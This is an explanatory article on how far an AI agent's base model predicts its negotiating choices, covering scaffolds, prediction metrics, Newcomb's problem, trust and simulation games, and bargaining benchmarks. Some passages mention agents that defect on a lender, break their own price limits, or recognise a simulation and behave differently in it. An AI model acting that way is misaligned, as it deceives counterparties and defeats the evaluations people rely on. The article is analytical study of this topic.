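# Whether knowing an AI agent's base model is enough to predict its choices

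## What comes between a base model and an agent's choice

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, a neural network that reads and continues text, to act for a person or a firm. It can search for goods, write to sellers, make offers and close deals. Few owners build the language model themselves. Most use one released by a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so many agents with different owners run on the same few models. Someone dealing with another party's agent may know which model it runs on and little else. How well can they predict the agent's choices from that?

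Suppose a seller asks $20,500 for a used car and has an AI agent negotiate the price. The buyer also has an agent, which is about to offer $19,000 after three rounds of messages. The buyer's agent has learned which language model the seller's agent uses from the website of the firm that supplies it. The buyer and seller are the *principals*, the people for whom the agents act. The seller's agent is the *counterparty*, whose answer the buyer's side would like to predict.

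If the buyer's side knows which model the seller's agent uses, it could simulate the sale by paying for access to the same model, describing the sale, making the $19,000 offer and seeing how the model replies. But it would have to guess everything else about the seller's agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold around it, made up of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The probability that the agent takes action *a* is π(*a* | *X*), where *X* is the current state of the conversation and the function π depends on both θ and Σ. The model's name identifies θ at most, and may not do even that if the model has been fine-tuned.

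| Layer | In the car sale | Who sets it | What the buyer's side sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights | The named model | Its developer | The name, if someone discloses it |
| Fine-tuning | Extra training on past car sales | Usually the agent's supplier | Normally nothing |
| System prompt | "Sell by Friday, not below $18,800" | The supplier and the seller | Normally nothing |
| Tools and control code | A price-guide lookup, a rule that blocks low offers | Usually the supplier | Only their effects |
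| Conversation so far | Three rounds of offers | Both agents | The messages, but no private notes or lookups |
| Sampling | The draw that picks the reply | Chance, within the supplier's settings | Only the reply |

### From the weights to the reply

A model's weights are the numbers it uses to turn an input text into probabilities for the next piece of text. The developer sets them in stages. In pretraining the model learns to predict a huge body of text, and in later rounds it learns to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse certain requests. Work on training usually uses "base model" to mean the model after pretraining alone, which continues a text but does not reliably answer a question, while work on agents uses it to mean the finished model on which an agent runs. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) lists "base model" in this second sense among the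 components of each agent, and *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, applies the term to gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released already trained to follow instructions. The second meaning is also the relevant one for someone facing the car seller's agent, whose base model is the named model as its developer released it.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither the firms that build on a model nor its users can override, from defaults, which apply unless someone gives a different instruction. Tone and style are defaults, and so, presumably, is how stubbornly a model haggles over a car. A buyer who knows which model the seller's agent runs on therefore knows something about how it bargains by default, but the seller may well have given it other instructions. OpenAI adds that the document describes intended behaviour, which its models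 do not yet fully match, and that it covers the model rather than the whole product.

The buyer in the example had the model's name, which is not always available. Agents from different firms can find each other and exchange work through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google launched in 2025. Each agent publishes a "card" about itself. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists the card's fields as name, description, address, provider, version, skills and a few technical ones. There is no field for the model, and the version number is the agent's own. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide to the current version, explains that the design treats the other agent as opaque, so a client does not get its tools, memory, model or internal plan. An owner could still put the model's name in the free-text description.

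Guessing an agent's base model may work nearly as well as knowing it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues documented 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that nearly all rely on the GPT, Claude and Gemini families of models. However, each family contains several sizes and versions. The index also covers general-purpose products, so a car dealer's bargaining program could run on something else.

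Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights for a particular use. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, list it among the choices open to an agent's deployer, along with the model, prompts and tools. A supplier of car-selling agents might train the model on old negotiations and reward high prices. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) did something similar in *Used Car Salesbots?*, fine-tuning bargaining agents on financial gain. The supplier could still truthfully tell buyers that its agent runs on that model, but a simulation with the released version would use the wrong weights. Ren and colleagues note that changing weights takes more time and computing than changing the scaffold, which suggests that more sellers will rewrite a prompt than retrain a model.

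The system prompt contains the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, usually including the principal's private facts and goals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how this can work with real goods. The company recruited 69 of its employees for an office marketplace, and its model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each person's answers went into a custom system prompt for their agent, which then traded without consulting them again. One employee wanted to come across as nice and not as a haggler, another asked for hard bargaining with low opening bids, and a third asked for the voice of an exasperated cowboy.

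In the car sale, the most important line of the prompt is the seller's *reservation price*, the lowest price she would accept, say $18,800. Studying the base model can't reveal this number, because it is a fact about the seller. The buyer's side learns it only if the agent reveals it, and the agent may bluff. A prompt can also change from one day to the next. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose program assembles the system prompt at start-up from the sections that fit the circumstances.

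The model runs inside a program that researchers call the scaffolding or harness. According to *Phronix* (2026), this program selects what enters the model's limited input, offers the model tools, carries out the tool calls it returns, enforces permissions and feeds the results back. Each of these steps can change the answer to the $19,000 offer. For example, a lookup might return $19,600 as the going rate for similar cars; Madmon and Tennenholtz use an optional market-price tool of this kind in a stylised bargaining example. Code must also turn the model's prose into a formal move, a step that *SIA* calls answer extraction. If the model writes "I could do $19,000 if you collect it on Saturday", the code has to record that as either an acceptance or a counteroffer.

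Code can also take the decision away from the model. The builders of the coding agent put into the prompt whatever they cannot enforce through code, but a price floor is easy to enforce through code. If the program rejects every offer below $19,200, the model only words the refusal, and an agent with the same rule on any other base model would also refuse. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), which tests its methods on agents that students built for a hackathon, lists such rule-based fallbacks among the things a counterparty hides, along with its model, prompts and control logic. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer says that behaviours critical to safety come from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from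 the underlying model.

The buyer's side knows the conversation so far better than any other layer, because it wrote half of it. If the seller's agent has come down from $20,500 to $19,700 and turned down $18,500 on the way, the buyer has evidence about the seller's floor that it couldn't get from knowing the base model alone. But the buyer still doesn't know exactly what the model receives. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the program has to send it the history each time and may shorten it to fit. The model that answers the $19,000 offer could be working from a two-line summary of the first round, along with notes and search results that the buyer never sees.

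The last step is sampling, in which the program draws each next piece of text from a set of probabilities that the model outputs. Suppose that, with every other layer in place, the agent has a 0.7 chance of accepting $19,000 and a 0.3 chance of asking for $19,300. Two runs of the same agent can then end differently, and even the seller's own engineers, who can inspect everything else, would predict the reply correctly only seven times in ten on average. Suppliers can often reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature.

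### Three things a predictor might want

How much the layers hidden from the buyer matter depends on what the buyer wants to predict. A dealer who buys hundreds of cars a week might need only the average behaviour of all agents built on a model, such as the share that accept an offer about 7% below the asking price. Differences between sellers partly even out in this average, but it still depends on those particular owners' minimum prices and instructions. A laboratory that runs the model a thousand times on one standard prompt measures only how the model behaves under that prompt.

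A more modest aim is to predict the direction of a bias, such as whether agents on this model tend to settle lower than agents on a rival model, or whether a low first bid lowers their counteroffers. A buyer can act on such a prediction, for instance by opening low, without being able to forecast any single deal.

The buyer in the example wants to predict this agent's next move. Shapira and colleagues likewise distinguish describing language models as a population from predicting one specific agent, and they split the second task in two. In their own example, a seller called Alice has just received a $5,000 offer from a buyer called Bob. The predictor has to judge whether Alice will accept and, if not, what price she will propose.

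Being able to predict a model's average behavior and biases does not mean being able to predict an agent's next move. Suppose 60% of the sellers whose agents run on the model would sell their car for $19,000, the other 40% have higher minimum prices, and every agent respects its seller's minimum. A buyer who knows the 60% exactly, and nothing else, does best to predict "accept" every time and is wrong four times out of ten. Or suppose agents on this model settle $300 lower on average than agents on a rival model, while sellers' minimum prices range over $2,000. A dealer buying hundreds of cars can make good money from the $300 difference, but for a single car the seller's minimum matters far more.

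### How researchers score predictions

The simplest score is the share of choices predicted correctly. It means little unless it is compared with the score from always guessing the agent's most common choice. If an agent rejects eight offers out of ten, always guessing "reject" scores 80%, so a predictor that gets eight right is no more accurate than that guess.

AUC (area under the curve) avoids this problem. It is the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen accepted offer higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a predictor scores two accepted offers 0.9 and 0.4, and two rejected offers 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four pairs of an accepted and a rejected offer, three are in the right order (all but 0.4 and 0.6), so the AUC is 0.75. The predictor that always answers "reject" gives every offer the same score and gets 0.5, because ties count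 as half. AUC measures only the ordering, so a predictor can have a high AUC and still put the chance of acceptance at 90% when it is really 50%.

For the size of a counteroffer, the usual measure is R-squared, which compares a predictor's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the average)

Shapira and colleagues use AUC for accept-or-reject decisions and R-squared for offers. Suppose three counteroffers are $19,000, $20,000 and $21,000. Predictions of $19,500, $20,000 and $20,500 give an R-squared of 1 − 500,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 0.75. Guessing the average, $20,000, each time gives 0. Predictions in the wrong order, $21,000, $20,000 and $19,000, give −3. A negative R-squared means the predictor did worse than guessing the average each time.

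A variance share is the fraction of the spread in outcomes that one factor accounts for. It describes an experiment rather than a predictor. Suppose an experimenter tests two models, A and B, each with soft and then firm selling instructions. Model A sells at $19,000 with the soft instructions and $21,000 with the firm ones, and model B sells at $19,400 and $21,400. Changing the model moves the price by $400, and changing the instructions moves it by $2,000. Variance is based on squared distances, so the instructions account for about 96% of the spread and the model for about 4%.

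If the experimenter instead picks milder instructions that move the price by only $200, the same two models still differ by $400, but the model's share of the variance rises to 80%. A variance share therefore depends on how widely the experimenter varied each factor. A large share for "the model" in a study with nearly uniform instructions is weak evidence about a market in which every seller writes her own.

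## How accurate a prediction must be, and what limits it

How accurate a prediction must be depends on what its user stands to gain and lose. Suppose the buyer in the car sale values the car at $20,000 and knows that the seller's agent would accept $19,500. Paying that price would leave the buyer $500 better off. Offering $19,000 would leave the buyer $1,000 better off if the agent accepts. If a refusal ends the talks, the lower offer is better on average only when the agent has more than a 50% chance of accepting it. If a refusal only causes a delay that costs the buyer $50, and the buyer can still buy at $19,500 afterward, the lower offer is better on average whenever that chance is above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

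Philosophers and game theorists have studied such thresholds in two standard problems. In Newcomb's problem, an agent decides how to act, knowing that someone has already predicted its choice. In the trust game, someone decides whether to rely on an agent.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published this puzzle in 1969, having learned it from the physicist William Newcomb. A player sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box. The player can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast this choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The player knows the rules but not the forecast.

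| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Trade can have the same structure. A supplier might ship goods on credit only to buyers whose agents it expects to pay, and the goods arrive before the agent decides whether to pay.

Evidential decision theory tells the player to weigh each outcome by its probability given the choice. Let *p* be the chance that the forecast is right, and assume it is the same for both choices. The expected values are then:

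One-boxing: 1,000,000*p*

Two-boxing: 1,001,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000*p* = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*

One-boxing has the higher value when 2,000,000*p* is more than 1,001,000, that is, when *p* is above 0.5005. The predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin flip. At 95% accuracy, the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a value of 950,000 for one-boxing and 51,000 for two-boxing.

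The threshold is this low only because the prize in the opaque box is a thousand times the sum in the transparent one. For a prize of *M* and a transparent sum of *K*, the threshold is ½ + *K*/(2*M*). If the transparent box held $500,000 instead, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

Causal decision theorists reject the whole calculation. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and in either case taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. The choice is evidence about what the opaque box contains but doesn't affect it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports this view with the example of a friend who has seen inside the box. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty, so the player knows what the advice would be without asking.

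On this view, no prediction is accurate enough to justify taking one box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* cites Howard Sobel's argument that two-boxing remains the better choice even when the forecast is certain to be right. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* also argues that treating an infallible predictor as a special case is irrational. One-boxers answer that they end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrational people, much as business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers but did not become rich by sitting there. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one.

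The two sides disagree less about what to do before the forecast. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a causal theorist can agree that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, because the disposition leads the predictor to forecast one-boxing. The owner of an AI agent can do something similar by instructing it to one-box, which gets the million into the box if the predictor will read the instructions. But if the predictor looks only at the name of the base model, the instruction has no effect on the forecast, and the owner does better by telling the agent to take both boxes.

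### Why overall accuracy misleads

The 50.05% threshold depends on the assumption that the predictor is equally reliable for both choices. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, spells this assumption out for a predictor who is right about 60% of the time. Without it, the calculation needs two numbers. Let *a* be the chance of a one-box forecast for a player who one-boxes, and *b* the chance of a one-box forecast for a player who two-boxes. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000*a* and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000*b* + 1,000, so one-boxing has the higher value only if

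*a* − *b* > 0.001

The difference *a* − *b* measures how much the forecast responds to the individual player. Overall accuracy can be high even when this difference is zero. Suppose 90% of the agents that run on some model one-box, and a predictor who knows this forecasts "one-box" every time. The predictor is right 90% of the time, but *a* and *b* are both 1, so the opaque box is always full and an agent that takes both boxes gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If a predictor is instead right only 52% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, *a* − *b* is 0.04, and one-boxers average $520,000 while two-boxers average $481,000.

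A predictor who can tell models apart may look more responsive than this. Suppose half of all agents run on model A, where 90% one-box, and half on model B, where 10% do. The predictor forecasts "one-box" for every agent on A and "two-box" for every agent on B. The forecast is right 90% of the time, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1. One-boxers do much better than two-boxers on average, but only because most of them run on model A. Among the agents on A, the opaque box is always full, and two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers.

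An owner who knows the agent's model and the predictor's method can therefore work out the forecast in advance, and evidential reasoning then recommends two-boxing too. In one of the essays that Gallow reviews, José Luis Bermúdez argues more generally that people in realistic cases can get the available evidence about the forecast before they choose. Their choice then gives them no further evidence about it, so evidential and causal decision theory agree.

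The claim that a predictor is "right 90% of the time" is ambiguous in another way. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) reports the philosopher Isaac Levi's point that if 90% of the players forecast to one-box do so, it doesn't follow that 90% of one-boxers receive a one-box forecast. A player in Newcomb's problem needs to know what forecasts one-boxers and two-boxers receive, while someone deciding whether to trust an agent needs to know how many of the agents forecast to cooperate do so.

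### The trust game

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, describe a loan. Bob asks Alice for $100,000, which he can use to make a profit of $40,000. A robot acts for Bob, and "robot" here can mean any program. If Alice trusts the robot and it cooperates, they split the profit. If it defects, it keeps her money. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are:

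| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | Alice 20, Bob 20 | Alice −100, Bob 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Walking out pays Alice 0 whatever the robot would have done, so she should trust it when trusting has an expected value above 0. If *q* is the chance that it cooperates,

20*q* − 100(1 − *q*) > 0, so 120*q* > 100, so *q* > 5/6

Alice needs the chance of cooperation to be above 83.3%, because she would lose five times as much from a betrayal as she would gain from an honest deal. If she could earn a safe $5,000 elsewhere, the threshold would rise to 105/120, or 87.5%.

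Unlike the player in Newcomb's problem, Alice can make good use of a base rate. If 90% of the robots on some model cooperate, she earns $8,000 per loan on average by trusting them all, without knowing anything about the individual robots. But their owners may notice that she trusts every robot on the model. Bob can then make $100,000 instead of $20,000 by telling his robot to defect. If enough owners do this, fewer than 90% of the robots will cooperate.

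A forecast that responds to the individual may also be too inaccurate to act on, depending on how many of the group will cooperate. Suppose 30 out of 100 robots will cooperate, and Alice has a test that is right 90% of the time for both cooperators and defectors. The test passes 27 of the cooperators and, by mistake, 7 of the defectors. Only 79% of the robots that pass will cooperate, so Alice loses money by trusting them. If 60 of the 100 were cooperators, the test would pass 54 of them and 4 defectors. Then 93% of those that pass would cooperate, which is enough for Alice to rely on the test.

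### How much the model, the prompt and sampling each contribute

The law of total variance makes it possible to separate the contributions of the model, the prompt and sampling to an agent's choices. Let *Y* be 1 if an agent accepts an offer and 0 if it refuses, let *M* be its model and *P* its prompt, and write E for an average and Var for a variance. Applying the law twice gives

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *M*]) + E[Var(E[*Y* | *M*, *P*] | *M*)] + E[Var(*Y* | *M*, *P*)]

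The term Var(E[*Y* | *M*]) measures how much the average acceptance rate differs between models. The middle term measures how much the prompt changes the acceptance rate within a model. The last term, E[Var(*Y* | *M*, *P*)], measures the variation between runs of the same model with the same prompt, which comes from sampling. For real agents, fine-tuning, tools and the conversation so far would add more terms.

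Take two models and two prompts, with all four combinations equally common. The chances of acceptance are:

| | Soft prompt | Hard prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

A yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the total here is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. It splits up as follows:

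- **Model:** the averages 0.75 and 0.35 each lie 0.2 from the overall average, which gives 0.2² = 0.04, or 16% of the total.
- **Prompt:** the rates lie 0.2 from the average for model A and 0.3 for model B, which gives (0.04 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.065, or 26%.
- **Sampling:** the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the four combinations is 0.1425, or 58%.

The shares of variation in acceptance attributed to the model and the prompt depend slightly on which is counted first. The hard prompt lowers acceptance by 40 points on model A and by 60 on model B, and this difference can't be attributed to either factor alone. If the prompt is counted first, it accounts for 25% of the variation and the model for 17%.

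The best possible predictions, for someone who knows all the probabilities, are:

| What the predictor knows | Best prediction | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the agent | Always "accept" | 55% |
| The model | "Accept" for A, "refuse" for B | 70% |
| The prompt | "Accept" if soft, "refuse" if hard | 75% |
| Both | "Refuse" only for B with the hard prompt | 77.5% |

Knowing the model raises accuracy by 15 points for someone who knows nothing else, but by only 2.5 points for someone who already knows the prompt. Both models usually accept with the soft prompt, so knowing the model doesn't change the prediction there. With the hard prompt, it changes the prediction only for model A, from "refuse" (right 45% of the time) to "accept" (right 55% of the time). Agents with model A and the hard prompt are a quarter of the total, so this 10-point gain raises overall accuracy by 2.5 points.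 Even when both the model and the prompt are known, 22.5% of predictions are wrong because of sampling.

Accuracy can also understate how useful a piece of information is. Suppose the four probabilities are the chances that a robot will cooperate in Alice's trust game, where she needs a chance above 5/6 to lend. The highest chance she sees is 75% if she knows only the model and 80% if she knows only the prompt, so in both cases she never lends. Knowing both adds only 2.5 points of accuracy, but it lets her pick out the robots on model A with the soft prompt, which cooperate 95% of the time, and earn $14,000 on average from lending to each.

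These probabilities are invented. Later experiments that vary models and instructions, or run an unchanged agent repeatedly, show how large the terms can be in practice.

### When one side can pay to simulate the other

So far the predictor's accuracy has been fixed. But a predictor can often improve its forecast with extra effort, for example by running a copy of the other side's agent, and that agent's owner can anticipate this. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies what happens when both sides take this into account. It notes that Newcomb's problem resembles a trust game with simulation, except that Newcomb's predictor follows a fixed rule, while the simulator in the trust game chooses whether to simulate.

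In their main example, Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000, and if it defects, she loses the $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. For $7,000 she can simulate the AI and learn exactly what it will do. The AI either can't tell whether she has simulated it or can't react if she has.

It might seem that the company would now always cooperate. But if it did, Alice could save $7,000 by trusting it without looking, and the company could then profit by defecting. The stable outcome is a balance in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Here the company defects 7% of the time, because that makes the loss Alice avoids by simulating (7% of $100,000) equal to its cost. Alice simulates five times out of six and trusts blindly the rest of the time. The company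 therefore gets away with a defection one time in six, which is worth $25,000 on average, exactly what it earns by cooperating. Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000. (The 5/6 here is how often Alice simulates. That it equals the trust threshold in the loan to Bob, which has different payoffs, is a coincidence.)

When simulation gets cheaper, the company's behaviour changes but Alice's doesn't. At a cost of $2,000, the company defects only 2% of the time, while Alice still simulates five times out of six, because that rate leaves the company indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Her average gain rises to $22,500. If simulation costs more than $20,000, the arrangement breaks down because Alice would do better to walk out. Simulation makes trust possible here but doesn't guarantee it, because even when simulation is cheap, a bad equilibrium can survive in which the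 company usually defects and Alice leaves without checking.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap simulation of this perfect kind creates an equilibrium that is better for both players in a broad class of games where lack of trust is the only obstacle. In other games it can do harm:

- In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can help only the simulator. Haggling over the price of a car that both sides expect to change hands is close to this, so a seller has good reason to make her agent hard to copy.
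- Simulation can also hurt the simulator. In one of their games the simulator would normally earn 2. If the other player knows that the simulator will look, that player can commit to a different move, to which the simulator's best reply earns only 1. A seller's agent with a fixed price floor could work in the same way, since a buyer who discovers the floor must meet it or leave.
- Both players can lose when cooperation depends on a secret. If Alice could simulate Bob's choice of password and empty his account, Bob would refuse to go into business with her at all.

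All these results assume that a simulation reveals the exact action, including the outcome of any random draw, but rerunning a language model usually reveals only the probability of each action. The 2024 paper by Kovařík and colleagues examines this case and finds that simulation becomes useless in the simple trust game.

To see why, suppose that in the loan example Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate Bob's robot and learn its odds of cooperating. If the robot always cooperates, Bob could switch to one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still lend after seeing the odds. He could go down to 85%, where her expected gain of $2,000 from the loan just covers the cost of simulating. He could go lower still, because Alice has already spent the $2,000 when she decides whether to lend. She will lend to a robot that cooperates 83.5% of the time, just above her threshold of 5/6. But that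 loan earns her only $200 on average, so she shouldn't have paid to simulate the robot. If she doesn't simulate, Bob's best robot is one that always defects, so Alice walks out.

Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can also trust the robot partially. Suppose she can secretly use a safer but less profitable arrangement, which earns each side $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs her only $25,000 if it defects. Full trust is now her best choice only if

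20*q* − 100(1 − *q*) ≥ 10*q* − 25(1 − *q*), so *q* ≥ 75/85, or about 88.2%

Below that point she switches to partial trust, which is much worse for Bob, so he has a reason not to go lower. At 88.2% a loan earns Alice about $5,900 on average, enough to cover the $2,000. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob mostly sends this robot and occasionally sends one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts partially without simulating, and both players make a profit. Learning the odds can also help both players when they need to coordinate as well as trust each other. It can work better than perfect simulation, because a randomly generated password stays secret from someone who learns only the odds.

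But Kovařík and colleagues also prove that if the simulated player sees the other's move before answering, learning the odds never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players. A seller's agent that replies to a buyer's price offer is in this position. The buyer might still gain from simulating the agent, but at the seller's expense.

Choosing at random can benefit someone whose choice is being predicted. Gallow describes a player who must drink from one of two vials, knowing that a predictor has poisoned whichever one she expected the player to choose. The predictor is right 60% of the time but can't predict a coin toss, so letting a coin decide reduces the risk of poison from 60% to 50%. A player who reasons evidentially would pay a small amount to use the coin, but one who follows causal decision theory would not.

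Alice's task is harder in practice, because she has to estimate the odds that the theory gives her exactly for a fixed price. If she ran 100 tests on a robot that cooperates 83.5% of the time, her estimate would typically be off by nearly four percentage points. She could easily decide to trust a robot that cooperates only 80% of the time, which would lose her an average of $4,000 per loan.

The buyer also has to simulate the right agent. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other side might supply false code or change it afterwards, and that a capable agent might recognise a simulation and behave differently in it. A buyer who has only the base model has to guess the prompt. In the example with two models and two prompts, if she knows the model but always simulates it with the soft prompt, both models usually accept in simulation. She therefore always predicts "accept" and is right 55% of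 the time, no more often than someone who knows nothing about the agent. If she always used the hard prompt instead, she would be right 70% of the time.

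## Experiments that give different models the same instructions

Knowing the base model is most useful if models differ consistently in how they bargain. Researchers can check this by giving several models the same instructions and comparing the results. When every agent has the same prompt, tools and prices, any consistent difference between them must come from their models.

### Strategic signatures

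*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) compared six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic under the same instructions. In the main game, a seller whose item cost 40 units negotiated with a buyer who valued it at 60. A sale at any price in between produced a combined gain, or *surplus*, of 20 units, and the price determined how the two split it. Each model played 120 games as buyer and 120 as seller. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the second-highest profit as a seller but did poorly as a buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles.

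The researchers then had models negotiate with copies of themselves as the surplus increased from 10 units to 90. The seller got the larger share when the surplus was small, but the advantage passed to the buyer as it grew. This switch happened at a different surplus for each model, about 50 units for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and about 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ríos and colleagues call this a model's "strategic signature". They suggest that Gemini holds out longer as a seller, but the same model played both sides, so a Gemini buyer that conceded more readily would produce the same result.

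Some models also did consistently well at the expense of others. In a game where one side proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, Gemini 2.5 Pro got by far the larger share against GPT-4.1 mini, averaging a payoff of 83.35. It also outperformed the other models when it moved first in a resource-swapping game.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had thirteen language models negotiate with the same program, because when two language models bargain, the result depends on both. The program has a private price limit, a degree of urgency and a bargaining stance, and it makes and accepts offers by fixed rules with some randomness. A language model only puts the program's decisions into words. All thirteen models went through the same 1,800 negotiations with identical prompts and the temperature set to 0. Where a deal was possible, twelve of them averaged between 52%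 (Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro) and 69% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the surplus, while the much older GPT-4o-mini averaged 19%. Those twelve each closed at least 95% of the possible deals, so they differed in the prices they got rather than in whether they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the models into five bargaining styles, such as opening high and holding firm, opening high and then conceding, or accepting early. They also gave the program six characters, from candid to hostile. No model changed its style from one character to another, and each model's behaviour varied much less across the six characters than the models differed from one another. This is the best evidence so far that a base model has a recognisable way of bargaining when its instructions stay the same.

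The models' ranking also stayed similar when the researchers replaced their invented prices with data on 831 Amazon products. For the eleven models they retested, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the original, where 1 would mean an identical order. But in the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale, where the surplus was small or the program aggressive, the correlation with the overall ranking fell to 0.62, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from first place to fifth. Knowing one of a model's traits also does little to predict another. GLM-5.1 bargained hard when a deal was possible but sometimes broke its own price limit when no deal was possible, while Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro conceded quickly but kept to its limit.

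### Concession curves

A final price doesn't show how an agent reached it. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, tried to describe the whole path of offers with a curve:

*y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *x* is the round and *y* the offer. The function tanh is S-shaped, so the offers start near one level, move quickly for a while and settle near another. The total movement is twice *b*, *a* sets its speed, *c* its timing, and *d* is the level halfway. The fast part of the curve lasts about 1.32/|*a*| rounds, which leads to a rigidity index for a negotiation of *T* rounds:

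Rigidity = 1 − 1.32 ÷ (|*a*|*T*)

If *a* is 1 and the talks last six rounds, the index is 0.78, which means the negotiator made most of its concessions in a short burst. An index near 0 means it conceded steadily.

The researchers applied this to a house sale with an asking price of $240,000, in which the seller would accept $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Four small OpenAI models each negotiated with themselves 100 times. As buyers, they differed clearly in rigidity: 0.01 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.11 for o4-mini, 0.22 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.39 for GPT-4.1-nano. Human buyers in an earlier experiment scored 0.64. The models ranked in the same order when they could exchange only numbers. These figures are not robust, though, because the talks lasted only five or six rounds on average, which is few for fitting a curve with four parameters.

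The final prices are easier to interpret. Shah and colleagues also created six versions of the sale that put one or both sides in a strong or weak position, for example by giving the seller other interested buyers. They ran each version with and without a description of the house and the prices of similar homes. The table shows the median prices, in thousands of dollars.

| Model | Original sale | Six versions, with house details | Six versions, without details |
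|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 228.5 | 233.8 to 235 | 231 to 235 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225 | 225 in all six | 225 to 227.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 225 | 230 to 233.8 | 225 in all six |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 225 to 235 | 225 in all six |

GPT-4o-mini was very predictable, selling at or close to the seller's minimum whatever the circumstances. GPT-4.1-nano favoured the seller in all twelve variations. The other two models' choices were much harder to predict from their names. Leaving out the house details lowered GPT-4.1-mini's median price by between $5,000 and $8,800, within a possible range of only $10,000. GPT-4.1-nano was more rigid in a strong position than in a weak one when it had the house details, but this pattern reversed when it didn't.

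Shah and colleagues interpret the buyers' fixation on $225,000 as a failure to adapt. But their prompts for strong and weak buyers gave $225,000 as the buyer's "target price", so a model that kept returning to this figure was partly following its instructions.

### Which models do better

The largest comparison of this kind is a tournament that Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) ran in *GLEE*, a set of economic games played in natural language. Thirteen models from six developers played one another under identical system prompts. In one game, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum that could lose value with each round. In another, a buyer and a seller negotiated a price. The researchers varied the stakes, the number of rounds, what each side knew about the other and whether they could send messages. Shapira and colleagues later used these two games to train a predictor, and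 they count 960 configurations, about 64,000 games and 197,000 decisions to accept or reject an offer. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their individual scores are a poor guide to current agents.

Averaged over so many situations, the differences between models were small. When moving first in the splitting game, twelve of the thirteen models had gains within three points of one another. The exception, OpenAI's o3-mini, gained about seven points less than the researchers' baseline model. No model was best against every opponent. Mistral Large ranked eleventh as the first mover in that game, yet it was the best choice against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

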